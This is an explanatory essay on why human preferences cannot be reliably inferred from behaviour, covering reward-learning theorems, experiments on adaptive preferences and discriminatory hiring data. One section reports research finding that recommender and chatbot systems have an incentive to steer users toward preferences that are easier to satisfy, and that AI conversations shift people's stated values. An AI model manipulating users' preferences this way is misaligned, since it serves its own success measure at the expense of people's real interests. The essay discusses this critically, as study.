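Reg(π, R) = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of π under R)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

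This is because every reward function has an opposite. Let R be a reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The best policy under −R is the worst under R, so the machine's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to that gap. At least one of them must therefore be half the gap or more.

Suppose a machine has to choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth −1, without knowing which is which. If it picks one, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 whichever action is better. No other strategy guarantees a lower expected regret.

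The bound applies to a machine that cannot rule out any reward function or treat any as unlikely. Even a weak reason to think that people prefer staying dry would help the machine, but by the first theorem it cannot get that reason from behaviour alone.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face a milder version of this problem, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The anti-greedy account of the woman at the bus stop seems perverse, and the same preference might rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

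No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a program that contains p and R can produce π by applying p to R. Each of the three pairs in the table needs only the policy and a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever π does, then choose the action with the highest reward". These pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are therefore among the simplest explanations of the policy.

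Even if somebody found the right planner and reward function, they could reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back. This second pair would predict the same behaviour and be hardly any longer, so choosing the simplest pair cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the right pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A correct planner would have to include every bias and its strength. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

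One could object that the policy already contains such facts, since they affect what people do. Their answer is that the policy does not settle which part of the behaviour is the mistake. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing between such judgements adds information that is not in the behaviour. This is plausible, but the reversed pair is enough to make the case against simplicity without it.

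A more serious limit is that program length depends on the language. Anyone could design a language in which the right pair has the code "0" and every other pair needs millions of characters. Switching between two given languages changes lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. The result therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little code. Ordinary programming languages qualify, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

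Human brains may well use something like an unreasonable language, in which it is easy to express that someone wants to stay dry and very hard to express that she wants to get wet and always fails. But such a language amounts to an assumption about people, and somebody would have to build it into the machine.

Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the woman is greedy on wet days and indifferent on dry ones.

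### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as a case of Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is", but the practical point holds either way. They hope that a few simple assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

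One possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. Matching the bet is sensible under either reward function, even though the two are exact opposites.

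If we could see that Alice's decision process estimates the odds from the cards and bets when they favour her, we would naturally conclude that she wants the money. But we would need to know which part of the process represents the odds, which is hard to work out in somebody else's computer program and much harder in a brain. In everyday life we would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret people this way.

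### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues asked how few assumptions would be enough in practice. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two assumptions. Either the researcher knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or the person is close to optimal.

The researchers simulated people moving around small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person planned, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the person did. There were twelve types of people, including one who planned perfectly, one who looked only a few steps ahead, one who gave in to temptation, one who planned around it, and two who misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the types also made random errors.

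The researchers then gave the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measured what percentage of the best possible score it achieved. The average was 67.0% when the network had learned to plan from a simulated person who never made mistakes, and 79.7% when the simulated person was noisy but otherwise rational. It rose to 89.5% when the network learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, and to 86.4% when it started with a near-optimal planner and then adjusted it along with the rewards.

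These gains came with a loss, because a neural network only approximates good planning. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1%, while the learned planners earned between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but their averages suggest a less pessimistic conclusion. Across all twelve types of simulated person, the exact planner earned only 71.9%, because it did very badly with some of those who made random errors.

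Without the near-optimal start, the program learned the planner and the rewards together, with nothing to favour one explanation over another. It predicted what an optimal person would do in new mazes better than any other method, getting 72.4% of moves right, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. But its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the best possible score. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

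The near-optimal start is a normative assumption that is sensible for people walking through a maze but harder to justify for the student who keeps missing deadlines. Shah and colleagues also admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would weaken their first assumption. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates a narrower set of biases, those in people's attention.

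### When irrationality helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest score, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time. Some simulated people chose noisily, some were too optimistic or thought they had more control than they did, some felt losses more than gains, and some were short-sighted.

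The program knew exactly which bias each person had and had to work out which of 64 possible reward functions was the true one. For every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, the program learned more from a biased person than from a rational one at at least one strength of the bias.

This is because rational people who want different things often act the same way. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars whether or not she cared much about speed. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed, and merged if she didn't. When drivers planned three steps ahead, the program typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four candidates. When they planned seven steps ahead, it did almost no better than guessing.

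All this depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' program treated biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. This result can't be compared directly with the 79.7% in the maze study, because their score heavily penalises confident mistakes, whereas in the mazes it was often enough to find the best square. Chan and colleagues also found that a program that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed noise.

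They used simulated people because they could not have checked their answers against what real volunteers wanted. They would have had to infer that from what the volunteers did or said, which again requires a theory of the volunteers' biases. Their results therefore show how much one could learn from people whose biases one already understood.

### How much a small error matters

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters whether rewards inferred with a nearly correct model are themselves nearly correct. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result on this question.

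When choices lie on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a dial, a model that predicts a person's behaviour almost perfectly can still lead a program to infer the wrong reward. Suppose the dial runs from 0 to 1 and a person's true reward favours settings near 0, but she greatly overrates a tiny range at the very top, and the only choice on record is a 1. A program that assumes her errors are merely random will infer that she likes high settings. The range can be so narrow that her overall behaviour is almost identical to what the program expects. Hong and co-authors showed that one can construct such a person for any continuous set of actions, any assumed model and any finite record. However close her behaviour is to the model, the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half of the largest value possible.

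They consider this unlikely in practice, because her bias has to fall exactly on the recorded choices and nowhere else. Under a condition that excludes such cases, they proved that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and is zero if they are the same. The number c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward parameters move away from their best values. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

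The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. This seems to hold for a choice between chocolate and vanilla, since a person who prefers chocolate will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues themselves give an exception, a small maze in which going up is best when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

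The researchers also tested the idea on ten volunteers, who played Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The program had to infer the landing pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to copy the players and mixed it into the program's model of them in increasing proportions. As the model came closer to how people flew, the error in the inferred position fell.

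This is encouraging, and it is rare evidence from real people. But the program had to find only a single number, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had placed the pad themselves.

### Errors that leave no guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for an action are numerically close, but a machine that maximises one will do the opposite of a machine that maximises the other. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1, which is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites.

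Some mistakes are harmless by this measure. Assuming the wrong β, for instance, does not change the ranking of policies if the noisy-choice model is otherwise correct. But unless the analyst restricts the possible reward functions, even the smallest error in the discount factor, which describes how much people discount the future, means that the distance is no longer guaranteed to be below 0.5.

In an invented example, a person turns down an offer, and the program assumes that she values a reward one step later at 0.99 of its immediate value. The program could explain her refusal by assuming that the offer carries a reward of −1 now, or a reward of 989 now and −1,000 a step later, since 989 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −1. The two explanations are equivalent if the factor really is 0.99. If it is 0.98, the second adds up to 989 − 980 = +9, which makes the offer she refused look attractive. With larger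 rewards, an even smaller error in the factor would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small errors about what each action leads to. They also found that the standard noisy models offer no protection against small errors in the observed behaviour. In the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, while someone who prefers B by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time. The two records are easy to confuse, although the preferences are opposite. The confusion may matter, because choices alone do not fix β, and a stronger preference with a lower β could produce the same percentages.

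A preference for small or simple rewards would lead a program to favour the explanation with −1 over the strange one with 989 and −1,000. Simplicity may well help here, unlike in the case of the unknown planner. Skalse (2025) acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the analysis is essentially of the worst case. The thesis includes an example in which prior knowledge about the reward makes errors in the discount factor harmless. But such knowledge has to be true of the person, and the thesis also shows that fixing only the overall size of the rewards does not solve the problem of small errors in behaviour.

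The thesis adds that even a correct model may not determine the reward well enough for a machine to act well in a new environment. However, Rawat and Rust cite a proof from 2022 that a learned reward will carry over if the effects of actions differ enough between the original environments.

A wrong model may also fit the data perfectly. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, a standard noisy model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening, but the reward it infers may not be the person's own. An analyst therefore cannot rely on a bad fit to reveal a bias.

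### Habits that confirm themselves

Some mistakes disappear as people gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what someone wants while she is still finding out what works. Other mistakes persist because they distort the experience people learn from. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from what she believes happened.

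A commuter who remembers half of all late buses as having been on time will think that a bus that is on time 20% of the time is on time 60% of the time (20% + ½ × 80%). She will behave exactly like a commuter with a perfect memory whose bus is on time 60% of the time. Biechy and her co-authors proved that an observer who sees only the choices can never do better than chance at telling the two commuters apart, however long the record. An observer could look up when the buses came, but it is harder to look up whether a meal was satisfying or an evening well spent.

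Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which the surer a person already is, the more failures she dismisses. She may settle on an inferior option and never leave it, in which case more data will only record more of the same habit. They propose that the observer intervene by making her favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person would eventually give up on it, while someone with a strong enough confirmation bias would carry on. They proved that a long enough run of failures can distinguish the two with as little error as one likes, provided that the person is confident enough at the start.

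The test is an unpleasant way to find out what somebody wants, and it works only if these two kinds of person are the only ones possible. A commuter who keeps taking a late bus because she likes the driver would also carry on, and the test would wrongly count her as biased.

### How much of this is a worst case

Most of these theorems describe remote possibilities when somebody can state the goal independently, as in landing a spacecraft or crossing a maze. If players crash the spacecraft, researchers can dismiss the idea that they wanted to. Researchers can also check the inferred reward against the known one and improve their model of people's mistakes. The experiments so far suggest that better models of those mistakes lead to more accurate inferred rewards.

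Common sense also rules out most of the absurd explanations when a person's goal is unknown, but it often leaves two or more reasonable ones. Suppose a woman pays for a gym membership every month and goes twice a year. She may want to exercise and overestimate her future willpower, or she may simply like knowing she could go. A helpful app would remind her to go in the first case and leave her alone in the second. The same difficulty arises with a manager who sincerely disapproves of rejecting applicants from one group but keeps doing it.

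No record of the woman's visits, however detailed, will settle which view is right. One could ask her, but if she says she wants to exercise, somebody still has to decide whether to rely on her words or her behaviour. This is a practical obstacle for a system meant to learn people's values.

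## Preferences that have adapted to deprivation

Suppose a program accounts for the options a woman had and the errors she tends to make, and correctly infers what she prefers. She may still want very little, because for years she has had very little and has seen no chance of more. Satisfying her preferences would then leave her about as deprived as before.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma did not complain or protest, and according to Nussbaum she spent no time wishing for another arrangement, because she knew things would not change. A reward function fitted to her behaviour would assign promotion a low value, but even if that value accurately reflected her preferences, it seems a poor reason not to promote her.

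### What makes a preference adaptive

An adaptive preference is one that a person has formed or lowered in response to restricted options. The restriction must have changed the preference itself. Suppose a worker no longer applies for promotion. At least six explanations are possible, and what she would do if her employer offered her the job tomorrow depends on which is correct.

| Explanation | What has changed | If offered the job |
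|---|---|---|
| Constrained choice | Only her behaviour: she wants the job but thinks applying is pointless | Takes it |
| Change of mind | She has learned that managers work most weekends | Declines |
| Learned expertise | Years of practice have taught her to enjoy skilled work that managers have no time for | Declines |
| Sensible acceptance | She let go of a wish she could not fulfil, but still thinks it is a good job | May well take it |
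| Sour grapes | She could not have the job, so she persuaded herself that it is a bad one | Often takes it |
| Resignation | She has come to believe that what she wants does not matter | May not believe the offer is meant for her |

Acceptance and sour grapes both fit the definition. Constrained choice does not, because her wishes stay the same. A change of mind and learned expertise do not fit either, because she could have reached the same view even if the job had been open to her. Resignation is harder to classify because she may still want the job.

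A preference can fit this definition without anything being wrong. A child who stops wishing to fly like a bird has an adaptive preference and is better off for it. Many philosophers therefore use the term only for adaptations that make a preference a bad guide to something, and they disagree about what makes it a bad guide.

### Three accounts of what goes wrong

The standard example is the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster (2016) uses it to question utilitarianism in *Sour grapes*, a chapter from a book first published in 1983. If satisfying wants is all that matters, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he cannot have them, so it is hard to use his preferences to justify keeping them from him.

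Elster argues that the fox's preference is not autonomous because it was formed by a cause the fox does not recognise. Elster does not object to a fox who deliberately cultivates a taste for lower-hanging fruit, because that fox is planning his own character.

This test flags some harmless preferences and misses some worrying ones. Nussbaum points out that adults who have given up a childhood dream of being a great opera singer seldom decided to do so, and nobody thinks they need rescuing. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, considers a woman the test would miss, who thinks carefully, without fooling herself, and chooses genital cutting because it is her only way to marry and marriage is her only way to economic security.

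Amartya Sen started from entrenched deprivation instead. In Bengal in 1944, after the great famine, widows were more often malnourished than widowers and had more related illnesses. Yet only 2.5% of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), also by Begon, retells the case and explains Sen's point that a health service guided by people's satisfaction would treat the widowers first. The widows were rating their health rather than stating a preference, but a planner who relied on what people say they lack would make the same mistake with either.

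Nussbaum concludes that a preference is faulty because of its content, however it was formed. Her list of central capabilities sets out real opportunities that a decent life requires, such as good health, safety from violence and the chance to plan one's own life. In choosing basic political principles, she would give no weight to a habitual preference for going without one of these, but would count an equally habitual preference for having it.

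Serene Khader's 2011 account combines elements of both approaches. A preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if she would probably give it up after examining it in better ones. Khader doesn't want to call such people non-autonomous, because that makes it easy for officials and aid workers to ignore what they say. She recommends assuming that people generally want to flourish and first looking for what is stopping them. Begon reports that Khader thinks the Bengali widows may have been quite rational. A mother who gives her food to her children may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to look after her later.

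### The argument, premise by premise

The case against satisfying preferences runs like this:

1. A person's life goes well to the extent that she has what she prefers.
2. Long deprivation can make a person prefer her deprived condition, or stop preferring anything better.
3. So a person who has adapted in this way is doing well, and better conditions would not improve her life.
4. But she is doing badly, and better conditions would improve her life.

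The third statement follows from the first two and contradicts the fourth, so the first, second and fourth cannot all be true. Nussbaum rejects the first, but whether that is the right one to reject depends on the case.

The argument looks strongest for people who accept neglect as normal. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not considered themselves malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The fourth premise is very hard to deny here, because malnutrition harms people whatever they think of it.

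It is much easier to deny that a disabled person who is content with her life is badly off. On average, disabled people report being about as satisfied with their lives as other people, and sometimes more so, and many refuse cures. If we put this down to adaptation, the only evidence that they are doing badly may be the conviction of people who have never lived with a disability. Begon warns that dismissing their testimony can be an epistemic injustice, which is the wrong of refusing to believe someone about what she is in a position to know. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this injustice is built into Nussbaum's approach. If a physical disability always means lacking something on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, anyone who is happy with a disabled life has an unreliable preference by definition.

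Begon thinks Barnes overstates the problem, and proposes separating two questions that the fourth premise conflates: whether a preference is a good guide to the person's own well-being, and whether it is a good guide to what others owe her. A contented wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well and still have a claim to a lift in the town hall, even if she has never asked for one.

The same distinction helps with the worker who has stopped wanting promotion. Jayamma may know well what makes her content, and a better job might not make her happier. Her employer at the kiln still cannot defend paying women less for heavier work by saying that she does not mind. Anyone who accepts this distinction can argue that her contentment does not settle what is fair, without having to show that she is mistaken about herself. This is a weaker claim than saying she is mistaken, but it is safer.

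### Did their preferences change at all?

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, accepts the first premise but argues that the second is seldom true. Baber claims that critics confuse preferring something with yearning for it. A person prefers a better job if she is disposed to choose it over her current one when given the relevant information. Similarly, a dieter who no longer craves cheese still prefers it to tofu if she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight.

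Baber ranks Jayamma's preferences as follows:

1. A better job, without frustration
2. Her current job, without frustration
3. Her current job, with frustration

Since the better job is out of Jayamma's reach, she does as well as she can by staying calm. Her calm does not show that she prefers the kiln to something better. Preference satisfaction therefore supports the conclusion feminists want, that she is badly off because she is stuck with her second choice.

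Vasanti, another of the women Nussbaum describes, stayed for years with a violent husband. Baber thinks Vasanti preferred occasional beatings to homelessness and reasonably believed these were her only options. She left when it turned out that her own family would take her back. Baber contrasts her with the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, several of whom grew attached to their captors. One begged the prime minister to let her leave with the captors. The hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance because their preferences really had changed, whereas the women in Nussbaum's stories readily took the chances they got.

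This reading of Vasanti is persuasive, but the evidence for Andhra Pradesh is thinner. Baber calls Nussbaum's account of Jayamma's thoughts "highly speculative", but then guesses what the village women would have said if asked before the programme. The argument also depends heavily on its definition of preference, which counts anyone who takes a better option when it appears as having preferred it all along. Elster would say that the person had lost the desire and then regained it.

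On Baber's defence, the preferences that would be good to satisfy are the ones a person would have with adequate information. The person may never have acted on, mentioned or felt those preferences, so a reward learner may find no evidence of them in the person's behaviour.

### Is adaptation the problem?

Dale Dorsey thinks the whole category of adaptive preferences is a distraction. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (Eftekhari, 2021) summarises his argument that some moral consideration other than adaptation must explain why these preferences are troubling. A child who stops wishing to fly and a woman who stops wishing for enough to eat have both adapted to what they cannot have. Only the woman's case is worrying, and the obvious reason is that people need food and do not need to fly.

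Eftekhari replies that some adaptive preferences do involve an error in reasoning, such as the fox's step from "I can't have them" to "they are not worth having". That is a fair answer for the fox, but it does not help with people who reason well about bad options. On either view, a reward learner needs something that a list of choices does not contain. It needs an account of what is good for people if Dorsey is right, or information about how each preference came about if Eftekhari is right.

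Breakey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, arguing that adapting is often wise. The Stoics and Epicureans taught that wanting what one cannot get brings disappointment and anxiety, and makes one's happiness depend on whoever controls it. Someone who gives up such a wish is happier and more independent. Breakey also uses a test from Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), which counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. Most people want to be happy, so most would endorse having dropped a hopeless wish.

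Breakey denies that Vasanti adapted in this sense, since she never came to like the abuse. She hated it but thought she had to bear it. This is resignation, which people can learn from finding that nothing they do helps, or from others who teach them that their happiness does not count. Breakey also finds resignation in Sen's examples, and thinks reformers should attack the false beliefs while respecting the preferences.

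Breakey sets a limit on the defence of adaptation. A woman living under harsh restrictions may sensibly decide that she does not want a career, because wanting one would make her miserable where she is. That reason gives her no grounds for thinking that a career would be bad for her daughter, who may have other chances. Her preference can therefore guide what others do to her, with her consent, but not how they share out opportunities among other people.

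A learned reward function is easy to apply beyond this limit. If a careers service fitted one to the mothers' choices and used it to advise the daughters, the service would be treating a sensible response to the mothers' circumstances as a fact about what women like them want. This could happen even if the service had inferred every mother's preferences correctly.

### The charge of paternalism

If deprived people's preferences are unreliable, somebody else has to say what is good for them, and critics ask what gives feminists or development workers the right to do so. Nussbaum takes this objection seriously and looks for a position between two extremes. Under "subjective welfarism", all existing preferences are equally good grounds for social choice, so Jayamma's wages must be acceptable because she accepts them. "Platonism" gives no weight to what people want, so it would not matter that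 the women in Andhra Pradesh were pleased with the changes.

Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should give people opportunities without forcing them to use them. For example, a woman with enough food may still choose to fast. Nussbaum adds that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's wish for freedom itself, so criticising preferences may serve democracy better than leaving them alone.

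Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, thinks this answers only half of the charge. It respects people in one way, by leaving them free to live by their own convictions, but the state still declares some of those convictions worthless. Begon illustrates the difference with a celibate monk and an asexual person. The monk can agree that the opportunity for sexual satisfaction is valuable and choose to forgo it. The asexual person may think her life lacks nothing without that opportunity, and an official list that includes it implies that she is wrong.

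The argument also risks being circular. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree on the list after reflection. But if a preference counts as reliable only when it favours what is on the list, everyone who disagrees is excluded, and any agreement proves little.

The charge of paternalism is strong against a machine that overrides people for their own good, but weaker against one that tells Jayamma about a job vacancy. Not telling her about it because she has never applied for one is also a decision about her life.

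### What conduct can reveal

A record of someone's behaviour cannot distinguish a settled value from resignation. Suppose three women work for a firm where a woman who applies for promotion has a 5% chance of getting it.

- Asha wants the job badly. It is worth 20 to her, and applying costs her 4 in time and embarrassment.
- Beth has never wanted it. It is worth 0 to her, and applying would cost her 3.
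- Carol once wanted it as much as Asha does, but the wish has faded after years of refusals. It is now worth 0 to her, and applying would cost her 3.

Applying is worth 0.05 × 20 − 4 = −3 to Asha and 0.05 × 0 − 3 = −3 to each of the others. If not applying is worth 0, the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 gives each of the three a 1/(1 + e³) chance of applying in any year, or about 4.7%, so no amount of data from these years would distinguish them.

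Suppose the firm begins to promote women fairly and the chance of promotion rises to 50%. Applying is now worth 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 to Asha, who will almost certainly apply. Beth and Carol behave as before. Widening the options has revealed Asha's wish, but not which of the other two has a settled value and which has adapted.

A person who eagerly takes a new option gives much better evidence than one who does not. Even Asha will do so only if she believes the firm has changed. Baber notes that people who have always seen things go badly may reasonably doubt that a new scheme will work, so a learner should not conclude much from the first few months. Carol's wish might also return once she has seen other women promoted.

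Older records would help with Carol, since they would show that she used to apply. They wouldn't help with someone who has been deprived since childhood and has no earlier preferences to compare, but independent measurements can. In Bengal, the widows' poor nutrition gave reason to doubt their good opinion of their own health.

Another method is to ask people what they would choose if they had other options. Begon thinks such answers may be reliable when choices and expressed satisfaction are not. They still need interpreting. In surveys that Baber discusses, the share of Nigerian women who said a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suspects that many women had been reporting the local rules, and only later learned that other people live by different ones. The fall may therefore mean that women's values changed, or that women began to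 state values they already had.

People who have lived both ways are probably the most convincing witnesses. Nussbaum says the women of Andhra Pradesh would not choose to go back. But the programme changed the women as well as their options, and somebody has to judge whether it changed them for the better. Nussbaum acknowledges this when she discusses educational videos made by an Indian organisation of self-employed women. If the videos had taught women to hide at home all day, nobody would call the result progress, however sincerely the women preferred it. We trust the new preferences partly because we already think self-respect and earning a living are good.

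### Preferences that AI systems help to form

In all these cases, the deprivation came before anyone tried to learn from it, but a system that learns what people want and acts on it can also change what they want. According to a 2022 analysis by Krueger and colleagues, cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), recommender systems gain an incentive to move people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose a lonely man wants human company, which a service can arrange one time in ten. If the service got him to want a chatbot instead, which it can provide nine times in ten, its success rate would rise from 10% to 90% without his seeing any more people.

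Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied a similar shift in preferences. In two experiments, people chose whether to talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which kind it was, and gave them five minutes to chat. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even when they had asked for a human. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were about personal matters.

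The random assignment rules out the explanation that people who like AI seek it out. The new preference isn't necessarily bad, since some participants may just have changed their minds after learning that the AI was better than they expected. But Shi and colleagues note that people who often use AI for emotional support frequently lack human support. Someone who turns to a chatbot because nobody else is free, and ends up preferring it, has adapted to restricted options. Her chat history would look the same as that of someone who had found the AI better than expected.

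Even a chatbot told not to steer people can affect the values they report. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice on three real dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their values each time. For the second dilemma, some talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The chatbots' instructions named no values and ruled out recommending a decision. Those who chatted gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

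Such a brief shift is more of a measurement problem than an adaptive preference, because a system that asks people about their values right after talking with them will partly record its own influence.

Systems that are not personalised can also have such effects, so switching personalisation off would not always prevent them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who asked language models for advice on five days. Several of the changes in how they interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised.

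Other evidence suggests that people's views can be quite stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) recontacted 530 people who had described about 22 months earlier how they wanted AI models to behave. When shown their old answers, 488 of them (92%) agreed that these still represented their preferences. This is reassuring about stated principles for AI, but it is weaker evidence about whom people turn to when they are upset. It is also easy to agree with something one wrote oneself.

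Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that, because interaction can change preferences, measuring success by whether people's expressed preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that has shaped them. A designer also has to decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences count. One cautious rule, from Carroll and colleagues, allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by the standard of every preference the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it.

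They instead propose limits on how a system may change people. Two of these are that it should not increase the conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values, and that she should endorse what happened when she looks back at the end. Both are sensible, but complete resignation could satisfy them. A woman who has stopped wanting anything better feels little inner conflict, and the Stockholm hostages stood by their captors afterwards. Protection against this would have to come from their other requirements, such as limiting manipulation and keeping people's beliefs accurate.

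*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas more directly. Satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as helping someone flourish, so its criteria are whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. An auditor could check some of this, such as whether the lonely man can still easily find human company, without first deciding which of his preferences are really his own.

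## Prejudice in recorded choices

The choices people make about each other can wrong the person affected. If a recruiter passes over an applicant because of her race, the record shows only that he did not call her, and a program that learns reward functions will attribute this to something he wants. That explanation may be right, since he may have a prejudice he thinks is justified. But he may instead have a prejudice that he would reject if he noticed it, and that affects him only when he skims a pile of applications. Or he may care only about hiring good workers and believe, rightly or wrongly, that people of her race tend to be worse at the job. Economists call this last case statistical discrimination.

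A recruiter may reject an applicant because of a prejudice he endorses, a prejudice he would disown, or a belief about how well different groups work. The applicant loses the job in all three cases, but a model of the recruiter should put the first in his reward function, the second in his planner, and the third in his beliefs.

### What a name is worth

In 2001 and 2002, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés names common among white Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and the other half names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. The random assignment made the two sets otherwise equivalent on average. Employers responded to 9.65% of the applications with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding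 names.

A program could fit the noisy-choice formula to these responses by treating each application as a choice between calling and not calling. With β = 1, the weight of a white-sounding name is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds:

ln[(0.0965 / 0.9035) / (0.0645 / 0.9355)] ≈ 0.44

An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a call by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white-sounding name helped as much as eight more years of experience. A machine that sorted new applications by this reward function would continue to favour white-sounding names, and its own measure of success would not show a problem.

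Three imaginary recruiters could all have produced these figures.

- Frank prefers white colleagues and sees nothing wrong with that. A white name is worth 0.44 to him.
- Grace wants the best applicant and gives race no weight, but when she is skimming, a white name adds 0.44 to her impression of a résumé.
- Helen also wants the best applicant. She values each unit of expected productivity at 1 and believes that white applicants are 0.44 units more productive on average.

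We could never tell the three recruiters apart by observing more callbacks, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, but changing how they work might help. If all three had to read slowly, Grace's gap could close while the others' stayed the same. If they all received reliable test results for each applicant's skills, Helen would have less reason to rely on her belief about groups. Neither change would affect Frank. Real recruiters are harder to classify, because someone who dislikes a group may also believe its members do bad work, and may give that belief as the reason for their decisions.

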